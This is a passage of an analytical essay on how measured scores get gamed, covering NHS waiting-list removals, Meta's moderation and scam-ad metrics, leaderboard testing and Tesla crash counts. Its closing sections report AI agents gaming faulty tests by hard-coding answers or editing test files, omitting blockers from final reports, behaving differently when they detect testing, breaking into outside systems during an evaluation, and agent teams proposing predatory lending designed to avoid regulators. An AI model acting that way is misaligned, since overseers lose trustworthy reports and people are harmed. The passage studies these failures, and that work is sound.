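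Another source of unreported removals is *validation*, which means checking the list for people who should no longer be on it by looking for duplicates, asking patients whether they still want treatment, or having a doctor review their needs. But the number of unreported removals does not measure how much validation is done, because staff who find an ended pathway in time for that month's deadline can report it as completed. A hospital that improves its record-keeping could therefore report more completions and fewer unreported removals without treating any more patients.

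### A rise from one year and a fall from another

The waiting list fell by more than 260,000 after June 2024, and ministers attributed the fall to extra care. Watson and Fisher (2025) concluded in *Why is the planned care waiting list coming down* that the care on record was "not enough to explain" it. They wrote for QualityWatch, a joint project of the health think tanks the Nuffield Trust and the Health Foundation. In May 2025, hospitals reported only 86 completed pathways for every 100 new ones, so the list should have grown. It shrank because of the unreported removals, which averaged 244,578 a month over the two years to March 2025.

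HSJ, a magazine that covers NHS management, made the stronger claim that extra clinical activity had not produced most of the fall. The next day, the Nuffield Trust (2025) said only that the reductions were "not wholly due" to more appointments. NHS England replied to HSJ that hospitals were treating 2,300 more patients a day than a year earlier and that validation had only a small effect.

In a later, longer comparison, NHS England found that unreported removals averaged 281,000 a month, or 17% of all removals, from October 2015 until the pandemic, and have made up 14% since 2021. Figures that ministers gave to Parliament can extend the series. Karin Smyth (2026), a health minister, reported that 3.18 million of the 21.8 million removals in the financial year 2025/26 were unreported. Her earlier answer covered April to November, so subtracting its figures from the full-year totals gives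 those for December to March.

| Period | Unreported removals a month | Share of all removals |
|---|---|---|
| October 2015 to the pandemic | 281,000 | 17% |
| April 2023 to March 2025 | 245,000 | About 14% |
| April to November 2025 | 259,000 | 14.3% |
| December 2025 to March 2026 | About 278,000 | About 15% |

Each side is right about the period it uses as a baseline. Unreported removals are a smaller share than before the pandemic, but they have risen since 2023–25. The list would have grown without them, but this is weaker criticism than it seems, because when about one removal in seven is always unreported, reported completions can fall short of referrals every month while the list stays level. However, poor recording that stayed the same cannot explain why a list that used to grow began to shrink.

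The change in removals is more informative. If removals had stayed at their 2023–25 average throughout 2025/26, and nothing else had changed, the list would have ended the year about 245,000 longer. Ministers had been celebrating a fall of similar size the summer before, though the periods differ. Sky News' *Nearly one fifth of improvement to hospital waiting list under Labour* attributes that share to non-clinical activity, which is a far lower estimate. Chris Roebuck, NHS England's head of profession for statistics, told Sky News that record numbers of operations, tests and scans were now bringing the list down.

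### What happened to the people removed

An increase in removals is not a concern if the patients had already received their care. NHS England matched its weekly waiting-list data with hospital records and found that at least 73% of the unreported removals in 2025 involved some outpatient or inpatient activity, compared with at least 87% of reported completions. The true shares may be higher because the matching leaves out scans and some visits that could not be linked to a particular pathway.

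This makes it unlikely that most unreported removals are people whom hospitals forgot. But a patient can have activity without being treated, for example by seeing a specialist once and still needing an operation. About a third of the unreported removals had activity afterwards, which NHS England takes as a sign that many of these patients had started treatment and gone on to further care. That is reasonable, though some of the visits could also be by patients who had to come back because their treatment never began.

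NHS England also compared the reasons for removal, where the records gave one.

| Reason for removal in 2025 | Unreported removals | Reported completions |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment started | 49% | 50% |
| Decision not to treat | 23% | 29% |
| Missed first appointment | 11% | 1% |

The left-hand column covers only 113,000 of roughly three million records, so the similarity between the first two rows offers limited reassurance. It includes only records where staff had entered a valid code, which are not a random sample. Removals from the list with a code may well have been handled more properly than those without. Without assumptions about the other 96% of records, the true share of patients who started treatment could be anywhere from about 2% to 98%. The hospital-activity figures narrow this range considerably, but they cannot show what share still needed care.

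The right-hand column also matters because ministers tend to count completed pathways as care. According to an opposition politician's record of Commons exchanges, a minister told MPs in June 2026 that more than 85% of removals resulted from patient care and roughly 15% from validation. Both claims are wrong by NHS England's own account, because only about half of the completions with a known reason were for treatment, and the 15% includes much besides validation.

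If the 2025 activity rates also applied to the 2025/26 totals, up to 860,000 unreported removals and up to 2.4 million reported completions had no recorded hospital activity. Some of those completions were for patients who had died, had declined treatment or had been properly sent back to their family doctor by a specialist. Still, people who left the list without care could be among the completions as well as the unreported removals.

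### Thirty-three pounds per clock stop

The record of exchanges is on the statistics regulator's website, as an annex to a letter of complaint that Andrew (2026), the Conservative shadow health secretary, sent on 15 June. It lists 26 attempts by MPs from three parties to get information about removals. By Andrew's count, ministers answered four, gave partial or generic answers to 14 and gave no direct answer to eight. Those are the judgements of a political opponent of the government, but the annex also includes the government's replies, which are more useful than the tally.

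According to these replies, hospitals received £33 for each extra clock stop above an agreed baseline, under a scheme to encourage validation. NHS England paid £32,535,000 for validation in 2025–26, through the regional boards that buy NHS care. If all of that was paid at £33 each, it covered about 986,000 clock stops. The health department said it did not hold a central count of the pathways removed through validation. Its only estimate was for one "validation sprint" between April and June 2025, when around 250,000 more pathways were removed than a year earlier. It had not estimated the return on the money.

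The payment is *w* in the earlier notation, and it is the same whether the person removed had surgery last year or still needs it. That does not make the scheme corrupt, since checking a record and ringing a patient takes staff time, and £33 may do little more than cover it. A hospital that removes somebody who still needs care will probably also hear from them again, or from their doctor. But how much this discourages careless removals depends on how often anyone notices them. In January 2025, HSJ reported concerns that paying for validation would be "wide open to gaming". The baseline adds a further temptation, because a hospital can earn more by leaving old errors on its list until the payments begin.

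Under the rules, a clinician must agree before a hospital returns a patient to the referrer, and the patient and family doctor should both get a letter. When MPs asked how often hospitals followed these rules, or how many patients had gone back on the list after a wrongful removal, ministers restated the policy and gave no numbers. Caroline Johnson, a Conservative MP, asked about a patient who has waited a year and still needs treatment, as repeated checks have confirmed. She asked whether the figures would show the full year or a much shorter wait, and the health secretary did not answer directly.

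In its reply, the Office for Statistics Regulation (2026) supported much of the complaint about the data. It agreed that the published figures do not clearly separate patients who were treated from those removed without treatment, or identify people who later rejoin the list. It had nevertheless concluded in March that the figures met its Code of Practice. These positions are compatible because officials designed the figures to monitor the 18-week standard, and the figures can be accurate for that purpose without showing what happened to each patient.

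The timing of removals gives some evidence of what drives them. *18-weeks recovery stalls as admissions fall*, by the waiting-list analysts at Gooroo, found that unreported removals were high in April and May 2025, during the validation drive, but not unusual in November. Nuffield Trust's *Short bursts of improvement on NHS waiting list* noted another rise in January 2026. NHS England met its target of having 65% of patients waiting under 18 weeks by March, and HSJ's *Elective target hit after spike in ‘unreported removals’* quoted experts who attributed most of that month's improvement to a "record" spike in these removals.

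Removing patients from a waiting list can have a large effect on a hospital's performance against this kind of target. Suppose 62 of the 100 patients on a list have waited less than 18 weeks. If staff remove five of the other 38, the share under 18 weeks becomes 62 out of 95, or 65.3%. Removing five patients at random would leave it at about 62%. If the five had already had their operations, 65.3% is the more accurate figure and the hospital should have removed them sooner. If they are still waiting, the hospital has met the target by dropping them from the list.

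A burst of removals just before a deadline is therefore suspicious, as were the longer suspensions before Florida's school tests, but it is weaker evidence. The Florida study compared pupils involved in the same incident, whereas nobody has published a comparison of the patients hospitals removed in March with those they removed in other months. Hospitals also have an innocent reason to tidy their lists in March, when the financial year ends.

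NHS England's *Referral to Treatment (RTT) Waiting Times Statistics* set out plans for a nine-week effort in the summer and autumn of 2026 to improve the data, including an "analytical deep dive" into the reasons for unreported removals. Better reason codes would help, but a code records what the hospital believed when it closed the pathway. To find wrongful removals, reviewers would have to check whether a random sample of the people removed still need care, or count how many return to a list within a few months.

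### The trusts with "crack teams"

Under a programme called Further Faster 20 (FF20), the UK government sent teams of specialists to 20 hospital trusts in areas of England where many people of working age were out of the workforce. In a press release, the government credited the teams with helping to cut waiting lists three times faster than the national average.

The Health Foundation checked this claim, and Healthcare Management's *Think tank* summarises the results. The lists did fall faster at FF20 trusts in the year to October 2025. The first four rows of the table show the Health Foundation's breakdown, which leaves out one FF20 trust, in Sheffield. The last row is a rough calculation from the Health Foundation's finding that unreported removals rose by 26.9% at FF20 trusts and fell by 3.5% elsewhere.

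| For every 100 pathways on the list in October 2024 | FF20 trusts | Other trusts |
|---|---|---|
| New pathways | 257.1 | 276.6 |
| Completed pathways | 223.1 | 236.2 |
| Unreported removals | 39.7 | 41.7 |
| Change in the list | −5.7 | −1.3 |
| Change if unreported removals had stayed at the previous year's number | +2.7 | −2.8 |

FF20 trusts completed fewer pathways relative to their lists than other trusts, and their completions grew by 0.3%, compared with 3.7% elsewhere. Their lists fell faster because fewer people joined them. FF20 trusts had slightly fewer unreported removals than other trusts, so these removals do not explain the difference in levels between the two groups. But unreported removals rose so much at FF20 trusts that, without the rise, their lists would have grown while lists at other trusts shrank.

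That last calculation assumes that nothing else would have changed, which may be false. A trust that got slower at recording completions would show weak growth in completions and a jump in unreported removals, even if it treated everyone it should have. The extra removals might also come from data cleaning. The Health Foundation found no evidence that the programme had caused the faster fall.

The slower growth in referrals is equally hard to judge. One aim of FF20 was to reduce avoidable demand, for example by settling a question without a hospital visit, and referrals there rose by 1.1% against 2.9% elsewhere. The difference could reflect honest triage, or it could mean that people who needed a specialist found it harder to reach one. The table does not include patients whose doctors never referred them.

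### Referrals that vanished after 180 days

Hospitals can lose track of patients even when no target or payment encourages it. English family doctors send most of their hospital referrals through the NHS e-Referral Service, a computer system. When a hospital has no appointment to offer, the referral goes on a digital worklist until staff find one. According to NHS Digital's *Appointment slot issue data extract*, a referral usually leaves the worklist when somebody acts on it, and on one type of list it also leaves when an appointment date passes. Otherwise, the system removes it 180 days after it last joined a worklist.

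England's health safety investigators examined this rule in October 2026. According to HSSIB's *Electronic referrals for ongoing care* (2026), the rule's designers wanted to stop long worklists from slowing the system down. Digital Health's *New E-Referral Service still has issues* (2015) described the system timing out in its first two weeks for users with large worklists. The previous referral system already had the rule, so it was not a response to those timeouts.

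The investigators found that referrals had disappeared without the hospital's knowledge. The 180-day rule had removed some of them before anyone booked the patient an appointment, and nobody could establish why others had disappeared.

A rule meant to protect computing speed selects cases much as a hospital would if it wanted to hide its failures. The national standard is 18 weeks, or 126 days, so a patient still waiting when the rule takes effect has already missed it by almost eight weeks. A referral that staff handle promptly never reaches the limit. In the notation used earlier, *q* is close to 100% for the patients still waiting, although nobody chose them and the designers had no score to improve.

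These patients may also be missing from the official waiting list, depending on the hospital. If staff have copied every referral into the hospital's own administration system, as the guidance requires, a referral that drops off the worklist stays on the official list. Watson and Fisher point out that hospitals do not always include such referrals in their returns. The unreported removals include patients who disappeared from the official list but not those the hospital never entered, because the formula balances only the pathways that were counted onto the list. Watson and Fisher could not tell how many patients were in either group, and warned that those never entered might form an additional, unmeasured waiting list.

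NHS Digital's *Audit analyse and learn* describes a weekly file of every referral that left these worklists in the previous week after 180 days without activity, and tells hospitals to use it to make sure that staff are managing all those referrals. A hospital that checks the file can recover the patients within days, but if nobody checks it, the worklist is shorter and the hospital has no warning that patients are missing from it.

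## Deployed machine-learning systems: company documents and public records

Nobody stood to gain from the 180-day rule, and hospital records seldom show what anyone intended. Technology companies also run pipelines, and employees' memos about them sometimes become public. Some of these memos state a purpose, which researchers can only infer from an audit or a before-and-after study. The two best-documented cases come from Meta, which was named Facebook until late 2021.

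### Facebook's proactive rate

Facebook uses software that scans posts, along with reports from users, to find posts that break its rules. The software removes a post if its confidence is high enough, and otherwise may send it to a human reviewer. Reviewers also handle users' reports. The company publishes a *proactive rate*, the share of removed posts that software found before any user reported them. Rosen, the executive in charge of this work, wrote in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook*, a reply to press coverage, that the rate for hate speech had risen from 23.6% when the company began publishing such figures to over 97%.

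A user's report is a check on the software because it points to a post the software missed or had not yet reached. But the denominator contains only removed posts, so a missed post counts against the software only if a user reports it and Facebook then takes it down.

Suppose users publish 10,000 hateful posts in a month. Software removes 300, and reviewers remove another 100 after users complain. The company then adds steps to the reporting form, most people give up, and complaints lead to only 10 removals.

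| | Software removes | Removed after complaints | Total removed | Proactive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting is easy | 300 | 100 | 400 | 75% |
| Reporting is hard | 300 | 10 | 310 | 97% |
| Reporting is hard, and software later finds 45 of the other 90 | 345 | 10 | 355 | 97% |

In the second row, the software finds no additional posts, and 90 more hateful posts stay up. In the third row, the software gets credit for posts that users would have reported sooner.

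In 2019, Facebook cut the time reviewers spent on hate-speech complaints and made other changes that reduced the number of complaints, according to the opening of a Wall Street Journal report in Fox Business' *Facebook says AI will clean up the platform*. The report draws on internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, gave to the Journal, which concluded that the changes had inflated the apparent success of Facebook's moderation software in public statistics. Ars Technica's *Facebook AI moderator confused videos of mass shootings and car washes* (2021) adds that users faced extra hurdles when reporting posts, and that Facebook adjusted its algorithm in a way that led it to ignore more of their reports. "We may have moved the needle too far," wrote one of the employees involved. Andy Stone, a spokesman, told the Journal that the company had since removed some, but not all, of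 the hurdles.

In the documents, Facebook's motive is to save money. Human moderators cost the company $104 million in 2019, three-quarters of it for responding to user reports. Facebook wanted to cut the cost of reviewing hate speech by 15%, and the better proactive rate looks like a by-product of that effort.

The barriers probably accounted for only a small part of the rise. Facebook said that it proactively removed 15 times as much hate speech in 2020 as in 2017. That increase alone would have raised the software's share of removals from 23.6% to about 82%, even if complaints had led to as many removals as before. The published accounts do not estimate how many points the barriers added.

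The rate's more important omission is the hate speech that nobody removed. Facebook's employees also took samples of posts, ran the software on them and had people check the results. In March 2021, they estimated that the software was removing posts responsible for only 3% to 5% of views of hate speech, up from 2% two years earlier. For violence and incitement, the figure was 0.6%. The hate speech estimate is consistent with the 97% because its denominator is all views of hate speech, including views of posts that nobody removed. In the second row of the table, the software likewise has a proactive rate of 97% while removing 3% of the hateful posts.

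Readers could easily confuse the two rates. In 2018, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, predicted that by the end of 2019 the company's systems would "proactively detect the vast majority of problematic content". His prediction concerned the rate with the larger denominator, which counts all problematic content. One data scientist pointed out that if Facebook misses 95% of violations, a group might commit 100 of them before it receives the five strikes that bring a penalty.

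### Prevalence as the answer

Rosen agreed that the proactive rate does not show what the company misses, and asked people to judge Facebook by *prevalence*, the share of content views that contain hate speech. Prevalence was about 0.05% and had fallen by almost half over the previous three quarters.

Prevalence fixes the fault in the proactive rate. A hateful post counts if people see it, whether or not anyone complains, so making complaints harder cannot improve the figure and may worsen it by leaving more posts up. Prevalence also reflects reduced distribution, which removal figures don't count. Facebook may show a post to fewer people when its software suspects the post is hateful but isn't sure. Rosen defends the high threshold for removal, arguing that a lower one would take down posts by people who are describing or condemning hate speech.

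Prevalence also has weaknesses. Its denominator includes views of harmless content, so if those views doubled and nothing else changed, prevalence would fall by nearly half. It is also an average, so it can be low even when one country has a great deal of hate speech. Facebook estimated that it identified 0.23% of the hate speech posted in Afghanistan, where it lacked a dictionary of slurs in the local languages. And when Facebook only shows a post to fewer people, the account that posted it goes unpunished.

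Rosen's figures also start well after the 2019 changes, so they cannot show what those changes did. Prevalence is a better score for the platform as a whole, but it does not show that the proactive rate is a good score for the software.

The changes to reporting were diversion in the sense used here, because fewer of the posts that users wanted to report reached the check, a human reviewer. Some of this may have been honest triage, since users also report posts that break no rule. To find out, Facebook would have had to review a random sample of the complaints it ignored. Instead it relied more on software to choose which complaints to review, so the software helped decide which complaints about its own misses a person would read. In March 2020 Facebook warned that it was short of moderators, so software would sort users' reports and some would get no human review. Axios' *Facebook's content-review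 black hole* (2023) found that some reports the software rated as lower risk were still getting no human review three years later.

According to Santa Clara County's lawsuit against Meta, *Complaint for Violations of the False Advertising Law* (2026), a 2023 internal analysis of about 100,000 valid scam reports from users found that the company had wrongly rejected or ignored 96% of them. Triage that discards nearly all valid reports is hard to defend, though the figure comes from the party suing Meta.

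Meta still treats a fall in complaints as a sign of success. Its *Transforming content enforcement with AI* lists a reduction in user reports of high-profile impersonation among its software's achievements. Reports can fall because there is less impersonation, but also because people find the form tedious or learn that nobody answers. In October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram lacked simple ways to report illegal content (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*). The problems included unnecessary steps and "dark patterns", meaning designs that confuse or discourage users, according to SCL's *European Commission finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*. Meta denies the breach, as Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta and TikTok found in breach of Digital Services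 Act* records.

### Scam ads in Meta's Ad Library

When an advertiser submits an ad to Facebook or Instagram, automatic filters screen it before Meta shows it to users. Since 2018, Meta has also put ads in the Ad Library, a public database anyone can search by keyword. Officials in Japan used it as a rough test of how well Meta was controlling fraud. They searched for likely words and counted the results, so Meta's score was the number of scam ads a regulator could find.

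In December 2025, Reuters used internal documents to describe Meta's response, in an article carried by Carrier Management. Staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese users of the library searched for most when looking for scams. They repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted ads that looked fraudulent from both the library and Meta's platforms. A memo reported fewer than 100 such ads in the last week of the effort and none in its last four days. A prominent legislator said publicly that fraudulent ads were decreasing, and Japan did not introduce the rule Meta feared, which would have required the company to verify every advertiser's identity.

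Meta then extended the method to other countries, using a list of keywords for each that was "meant to mimic what regulators may search for". Staff stated the purpose more plainly than is usual in sources on diversion. They wrote about managing the "prevalence perception" of scams and making problem ads "not findable" for "regulators, investigators, and journalists".

Stone replied that there was nothing misleading about removing scam ads. He said staff check the library because fewer scam ads there mean fewer on the platform. He added that user reports of scams had fallen by 50% in a year.

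Both descriptions can be true. Suppose 10,000 scam ads are running and the regulators' searches find 100 of them. If staff delete those 100, the regulators' count falls by 100%, but the number of scam ads falls by 1%. The deletions stop 100 frauds, and Stone is right that fewer ads in the library means fewer on the platform. But the regulators were using those 100 ads to judge the other 9,900, and after the deletions they can no longer use their search results to do so. If staff had deleted 100 scam ads at random, the regulators' count would also have fallen by about 1%.

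This makes the case an unusual diversion. The patients whom English hospitals kept waiting in ambulances were worse off for it, whereas deleting a scam ad harms nobody, at least until the advertiser opens a new account. In the earlier notation, *s* is close to zero for the deleted ads. The damage comes from what officials conclude about the remaining ads and from any staff effort taken away from ads that more people were seeing. Comparing ads that match the regulators' keywords with ads that don't would show how much of the improvement in Japan was general. Meta could make that comparison, but Reuters doesn't report one.

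Two changes to the library went further. One made searches return only active ads by default, so frauds Meta had already blocked no longer appeared. That may be reasonable for somebody who wants to see current ads, but it hides past failures without stopping any fraud. The other made Meta's systems recheck every ad that a search brought up. This catches some scams that the filters had missed, but it also removes them from the results, so even a regulator who chose unexpected search terms would get a sample with a lower share of scams than the ads nobody had searched for.

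### Ads that moved abroad, and a target that growth could meet

The same documents describe a plainer example of diversion in Taiwan, which made large platforms verify all advertisers and set a fine of $180,000 for each unverified scam ad. Meta calculated that before this requirement, about 18% of its advertising there broke its rules against false advertising or banned products. Verification immediately cut scam ads by as much as 29% in the markets that required it. But many fraudulent advertisers target several countries at once, and when Meta blocked their ads in Taiwan, its system showed them more often to people elsewhere. Staff noted that the revenue had been "redistributed/rerouted" and that the harm would be too.

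Taiwan's digital ministry reports that investment scam ads fell by 96% in a year, after verification and several other measures. That figure could be accurate and still omit people abroad who saw the ads instead. An automatic system that spends an advertiser's budget wherever it can will move ads abroad without anyone planning it. Meta's analysts understood this effect, however, and wrote that only global enforcement would stop scammers from shifting harm to other countries.

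Santa Clara County objects to another of Meta's scores. Executives estimated that forbidden ads, such as those for scams and illegal gambling, brought in 10.1% of revenue in 2024, and they aimed to cut that share to 7.3% within a year. The county argues that Meta could reach this target simply by growing, which is partly right. Meta's revenue rose from $164.5 billion in 2024 to about $201 billion in 2025. If income from forbidden ads had stayed at its 2024 level of roughly $16.6 billion, its share would have fallen to 8.3%, about two-thirds of the way to the target. To reach 7.3%, Meta would also have had to cut that income by roughly $2 billion. The New York surgeons who operated on more healthy patients similarly improved their figures by adding easy cases to the denominator.

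### The official response

Several authorities have since acted on scam ads, though none has reached a final ruling. The US Virgin Islands sued Meta in December 2025, and Santa Clara County sued in May 2026. The county's complaint includes the Ad Library searches and alleges that they did not meaningfully change how common scam ads were. In October, Rhode Island became the first US state to sue (Horwitz and Paul, 2026, *Rhode Island Sues Meta Over Alleged Tolerance for Scam Advertising*). Meta called that suit "unfounded" and said that it had removed more than 159 million scam ads in the past year. Without a count of the scam ads that ran, that figure doesn't show what share Meta caught.

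The most serious official criticism so far came on 3 December 2026, in the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026). According to its preliminary findings, Meta had not properly assessed the risk of scam ads, had failed to detect fake accounts that post them in bulk, and had not given users adequate tools to report them. The Commission suggested advertiser verification as one remedy. If a final decision goes against Meta, it could be fined up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. Meta "firmly" rejected the findings, according to ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026). The Commission's announcement supports the complaint that scam ads are widespread and hard to report. It does not support the account of how Meta managed what regulators saw, because it does not mention the Ad Library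 searches.

### Private tests on a public leaderboard

AI developers also choose which of their results the public sees. On Chatbot Arena, a widely used leaderboard, users vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers to the same question, and the votes determine the models' ratings. Developers can privately test unreleased versions there. They advertise the rating of the version they release, while the ratings of the versions they drop stay unpublished.

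*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) reports that Meta tested 27 private versions before it released its Llama 4 models. Picking the best of many results adds luck to the score. If 27 versions were equally good and each rating had a typical random error of 10 points, the highest would be about 20 points too high on average, compared with about 6 points for two versions. Singh and colleagues also entered identical copies of one model and got different ratings, so luck affects real ratings too.

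LMArena, which ran the leaderboard, replied that private testing was open to all developers and helped them learn what users prefer, and that it published ratings only for models that developers released. The last point is a good response to the concern that a model was chosen for a lucky score, because votes cast after release are not biased by that choice and gradually dilute the part of the rating due to luck. Those votes do not remove a real advantage in pleasing the leaderboard's voters, which may or may not matter to anyone else.

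When Meta launched Llama 4, it advertised the LMArena rating of an experimental version tuned for conversation. The version people could download ranked far lower when tested. LMArena said Meta had not followed its policy as expected, and it changed the rules. This was closer to relabelling, because one model's score appeared beside another model's name.

Private testing alone is a mild form of diversion. A version that is never released harms nobody, and choosing the best of 27 attempts is ordinary engineering. Leaderboard readers lack only the number of attempts, which they need to judge how much of the winning score is luck. Several of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the same leaderboard, but reporting only the best of many scores inflates the result even if LMArena treats every developer fairly.

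### Crashes just after the system switches off

The counting rules contradict a widely repeated accusation of diversion against Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and controls speed while the driver supervises. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigated Autopilot's crashes into stopped emergency vehicles and reported in June 2022 that in 16 such crashes the system had given up control, on average, less than one second before impact. Many people concluded that Autopilot was switching itself off so that the crash would count against the driver.

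Switching Autopilot off just before a crash would keep the crash out of the statistics only if they counted solely crashes in which Autopilot was on at the moment of impact. Tesla's published safety figures include any crash in which Autopilot was on during the five seconds before impact. NHTSA's reporting order, in force since 2021, uses a 30-second window.

| Autopilot switches off | Counted if only impact matters | Counted by Tesla | Reportable to NHTSA |
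|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second before impact | No | Yes | Yes |
| 10 seconds before | No | No | Yes |
| 40 seconds before | No | No | No |

A switch-off in the last second therefore gains Tesla nothing under either rule. It also has an innocent explanation, since Autopilot switches off when the driver brakes or grabs the wheel, as people do when they see a fire engine ahead. The finding is not evidence of diversion, but it does raise the question of whether drivers had time to react.

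Tesla's count has a larger gap because it includes only crashes in which an airbag or similar restraint deployed. NHTSA noted in 2024 that only 18% of police-reported crashes involve an airbag deployment. Comparing Tesla's figure with a rate for all police-reported crashes therefore makes Autopilot look safer than it is, no matter when Autopilot switched off.

### How far leaked documents can be trusted

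Leaked documents are a selected sample. Haugen chose what to copy, journalists chose what to quote, and employees who write memos about a failing system may be more worried than their colleagues. Meta says the documents give an incomplete picture. It may be right, but it holds the records that would complete it. Even a clear memo does not establish who approved what. For example, Reuters found briefing notes written for Zuckerberg about scam ads moving between countries, but could not determine whether he saw them.

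Later lawsuits can make a single source look like several. The passages on the Ad Library in Santa Clara County's complaint rest on Reuters' reporting, so they do not independently confirm it. The county's lawyers say they worked from their own investigation and public documents. Independent confirmation could become possible if a court orders Meta to hand over the original documents.

These cases also do not show how common such conduct is. Meta appears in three of the four, which may reflect its habits, its size or the number of its employees who talked to reporters. A company that steered regulators' searches just as carefully but had no leak would not appear here, so the evidence is subject to survivorship bias. Experiments avoid that problem because researchers can set up the incentive and record every case, including the ones a system drops.

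## Experiments with AI agents working alone and in teams

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task step by step, reading files, running programs and sending messages until it treats the task as finished. Developers often chain several agents, so that one plans and divides the work, others build the parts, and another reviews what they submit. Each agent has access only to its own instructions and the files and messages it receives, so an agent that hands on work determines much of what the next one can detect.

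In one trial, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had 45 agents look for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects and review each other's findings. An arbiter agent decided which submissions were new and valid. It could not rule on findings that no agent submitted, but people who run such a system can look for these missed findings because software can log every message and file, including work that an agent dropped.

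### A channel for reporting faulty tests

Programming agents usually have to pass automated tests, and sometimes a test is wrong. An agent whose correct program fails a faulty test can give up, report the fault or force a pass. To force a pass, it can make the program return a fixed answer instead of computing one, or change the test files. Gomez (2026) examined whether agents would game such tests less if they had somewhere to report the fault, in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*

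Gomez used nine programming problems with tests that rejected valid solutions or contained wrong data. Across four settings, the experiment independently varied whether agents had a tool for reporting a problem to an independent authority and whether they had a written policy that prohibited both ways of forcing a pass. A fifth setting replaced the tool and the policy with a brief instruction. Eight models from five companies made five attempts at each problem in each setting.

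| What the agent had | Runs that gamed the tests, out of 360 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 85 | 23.6% |
| Brief instruction | 61 | 16.9% |
| Reporting tool | 54 | 15.0% |
| Written policy | 35 | 9.7% |
| Tool and policy | 19 | 5.3% |

The tool alone roughly halved the odds of gaming, and the policy alone cut them by a factor of four. Together they cut the odds by a factor of nine, about what would be expected if they worked independently. On nine comparison problems with sound tests, agents hardly ever gamed the tests, even without the tool or the policy.

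The baseline of 23.6% comes only from models that Gomez selected because they gamed tests. Gomez screened out six others because they did so in fewer than 8% of runs. If all 14 models were counted equally, the baseline would be between 13% and 17%.

The agents often noticed a problem without reporting it. Across all 1,800 runs, they raised a concern about the tests in their visible reasoning or code comments 44% of the time, but in the submitted answer only 12% of the time. In a pipeline, a later agent that received only the answer would usually not have known about the concern.

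With the tool, agents filed 154 reports, and all but one correctly identified the fault. Monitoring the agents' reasoning and comments caught the fault in 38% of the runs where the tool was available, and adding the reports raised this to 48%. Only two of the 154 reports came from runs that also gamed the tests. This is weak evidence for Gomez's view that the tool redirects agents from gaming to disclosure, because the agents that filed reports may be the ones that would have behaved well anyway. Adding the tool to the policy reduced gaming from 35 runs to 19, but agents in that setting filed 95 reports, so most of those reports probably did not replace an attempt to game the tests, though they were still useful to whoever had to repair the faults.

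If a developer left reported tasks out of an agent's pass rate, the agent could raise that rate by using its reporting tool on tasks it expected to fail. Gomez kept reported tasks in the count and checked separately whether each program was correct. Agents solved 50.6% of problems with neither remedy and 52.5% with both, so they were not using the tool to give up. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview filed reports in 53% of its runs with both remedies and solved no fewer problems than with neither.

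Two Google models accounted for all 19 of the remaining cases. One of them, Gemini 3.5 Flash, gamed the tests less often when it had both the tool and the policy, but more often when it had only one of them. Most of the 19 cases involved tampering with the check by changing test files. Across the four main settings, however, the program was correct in 70 of the 95 runs where an agent changed a test file. Some of those edits may have been closer to repairs, although nobody can rely on a test that the agent being tested has rewritten. In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) scored two small open models with a protected copy of the test code, which stopped this kind of tampering.

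Part of the tool's effect may come from the instructions, which told agents that reporting "is always preferable to gaming the tests", and the experiment cannot fully separate the two. The sample of nine problems is also small, especially since the baseline rate of gaming ranged from 2.5% on one problem to 77.5% on another.

The underlying problem also occurs outside small programming exercises. Gomez describes a 2026 security evaluation at OpenAI in which agents faced tasks that were impossible as configured. They looked for workarounds instead of reporting the faults, and eventually broke into another company's live systems. OpenAI's review listed "difficult tasks without a safe exit" among the contributing causes.

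### Obstacles left out of the final report

An agent can also pass on unfinished work without saying what is missing. In November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. In two of the company's tests, the new models failed more often than the earlier GPT-6 Astra to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. On most other alignment tests, the new models did about as well as the old one.

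Suppose an agent has to process 12 files, cannot find one, and reports that the job is done. A reviewer who checks the 11 results finds no errors, and the missing file is not counted in the error rate. This is diversion in the sense used here, which does not require intent. Whether the agent gains anything by it is a separate question. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers the subject under the heading "Blocker Deception", a harsher term than "omission", but failing to mention a missing file does not by itself show that a model was trying to look better, since it may have written a careless summary.

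The effect of the added instructions also does not show whether agents failed to report a missing file through carelessness or on purpose, because instructions can both remind a careless agent to report it and discourage an agent that would otherwise hide that the file is missing. Gomez's written policy reduced deliberate-looking behaviour in much the same way.

Models may also behave differently in tests than in ordinary use. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the system card, quotes OpenAI's finding that Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being tested. Mowshowitz argues that a model with the same scores as its predecessor may therefore be a step backwards. The scores alone cannot confirm this, but if the model behaves better when it suspects a test, they are weaker evidence that it reports obstacles in ordinary use.

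### Teams that stopped writing to objectors

In principle, one agent in a team can catch what another has left out. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, using 12 tasks in which a business goal conflicted with an ethical one. Ten were consulting jobs modelled on cases that US federal agencies had brought against companies. The other two were software jobs involving a news recommender that could get more views by showing misinformation and a hospital program that could save money by treating fewer patients.

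Teams of Claude Opus 4.1 agents generally did better than a single agent on the business goal and worse on the ethical one. In a blog post about the study, Shen and colleagues describe a job for a bank that wanted more profit from consumer loans. The single agent refused to target the most profitable customers, because that would be predatory lending, and proposed a financial health programme. The team proposed finding customers in low-income areas and offering them 18-month loans with automatic refinancing. It also added a compliance plan meant to minimise attention from regulators.

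The researchers found in the transcripts that a manager agent divided the job into narrow tasks, and any constraint it did not write into a task tended to be lost. Agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while agents doing financial projections or web searches mostly did not. An agent working alone saw the whole problem and always discussed the ethics.

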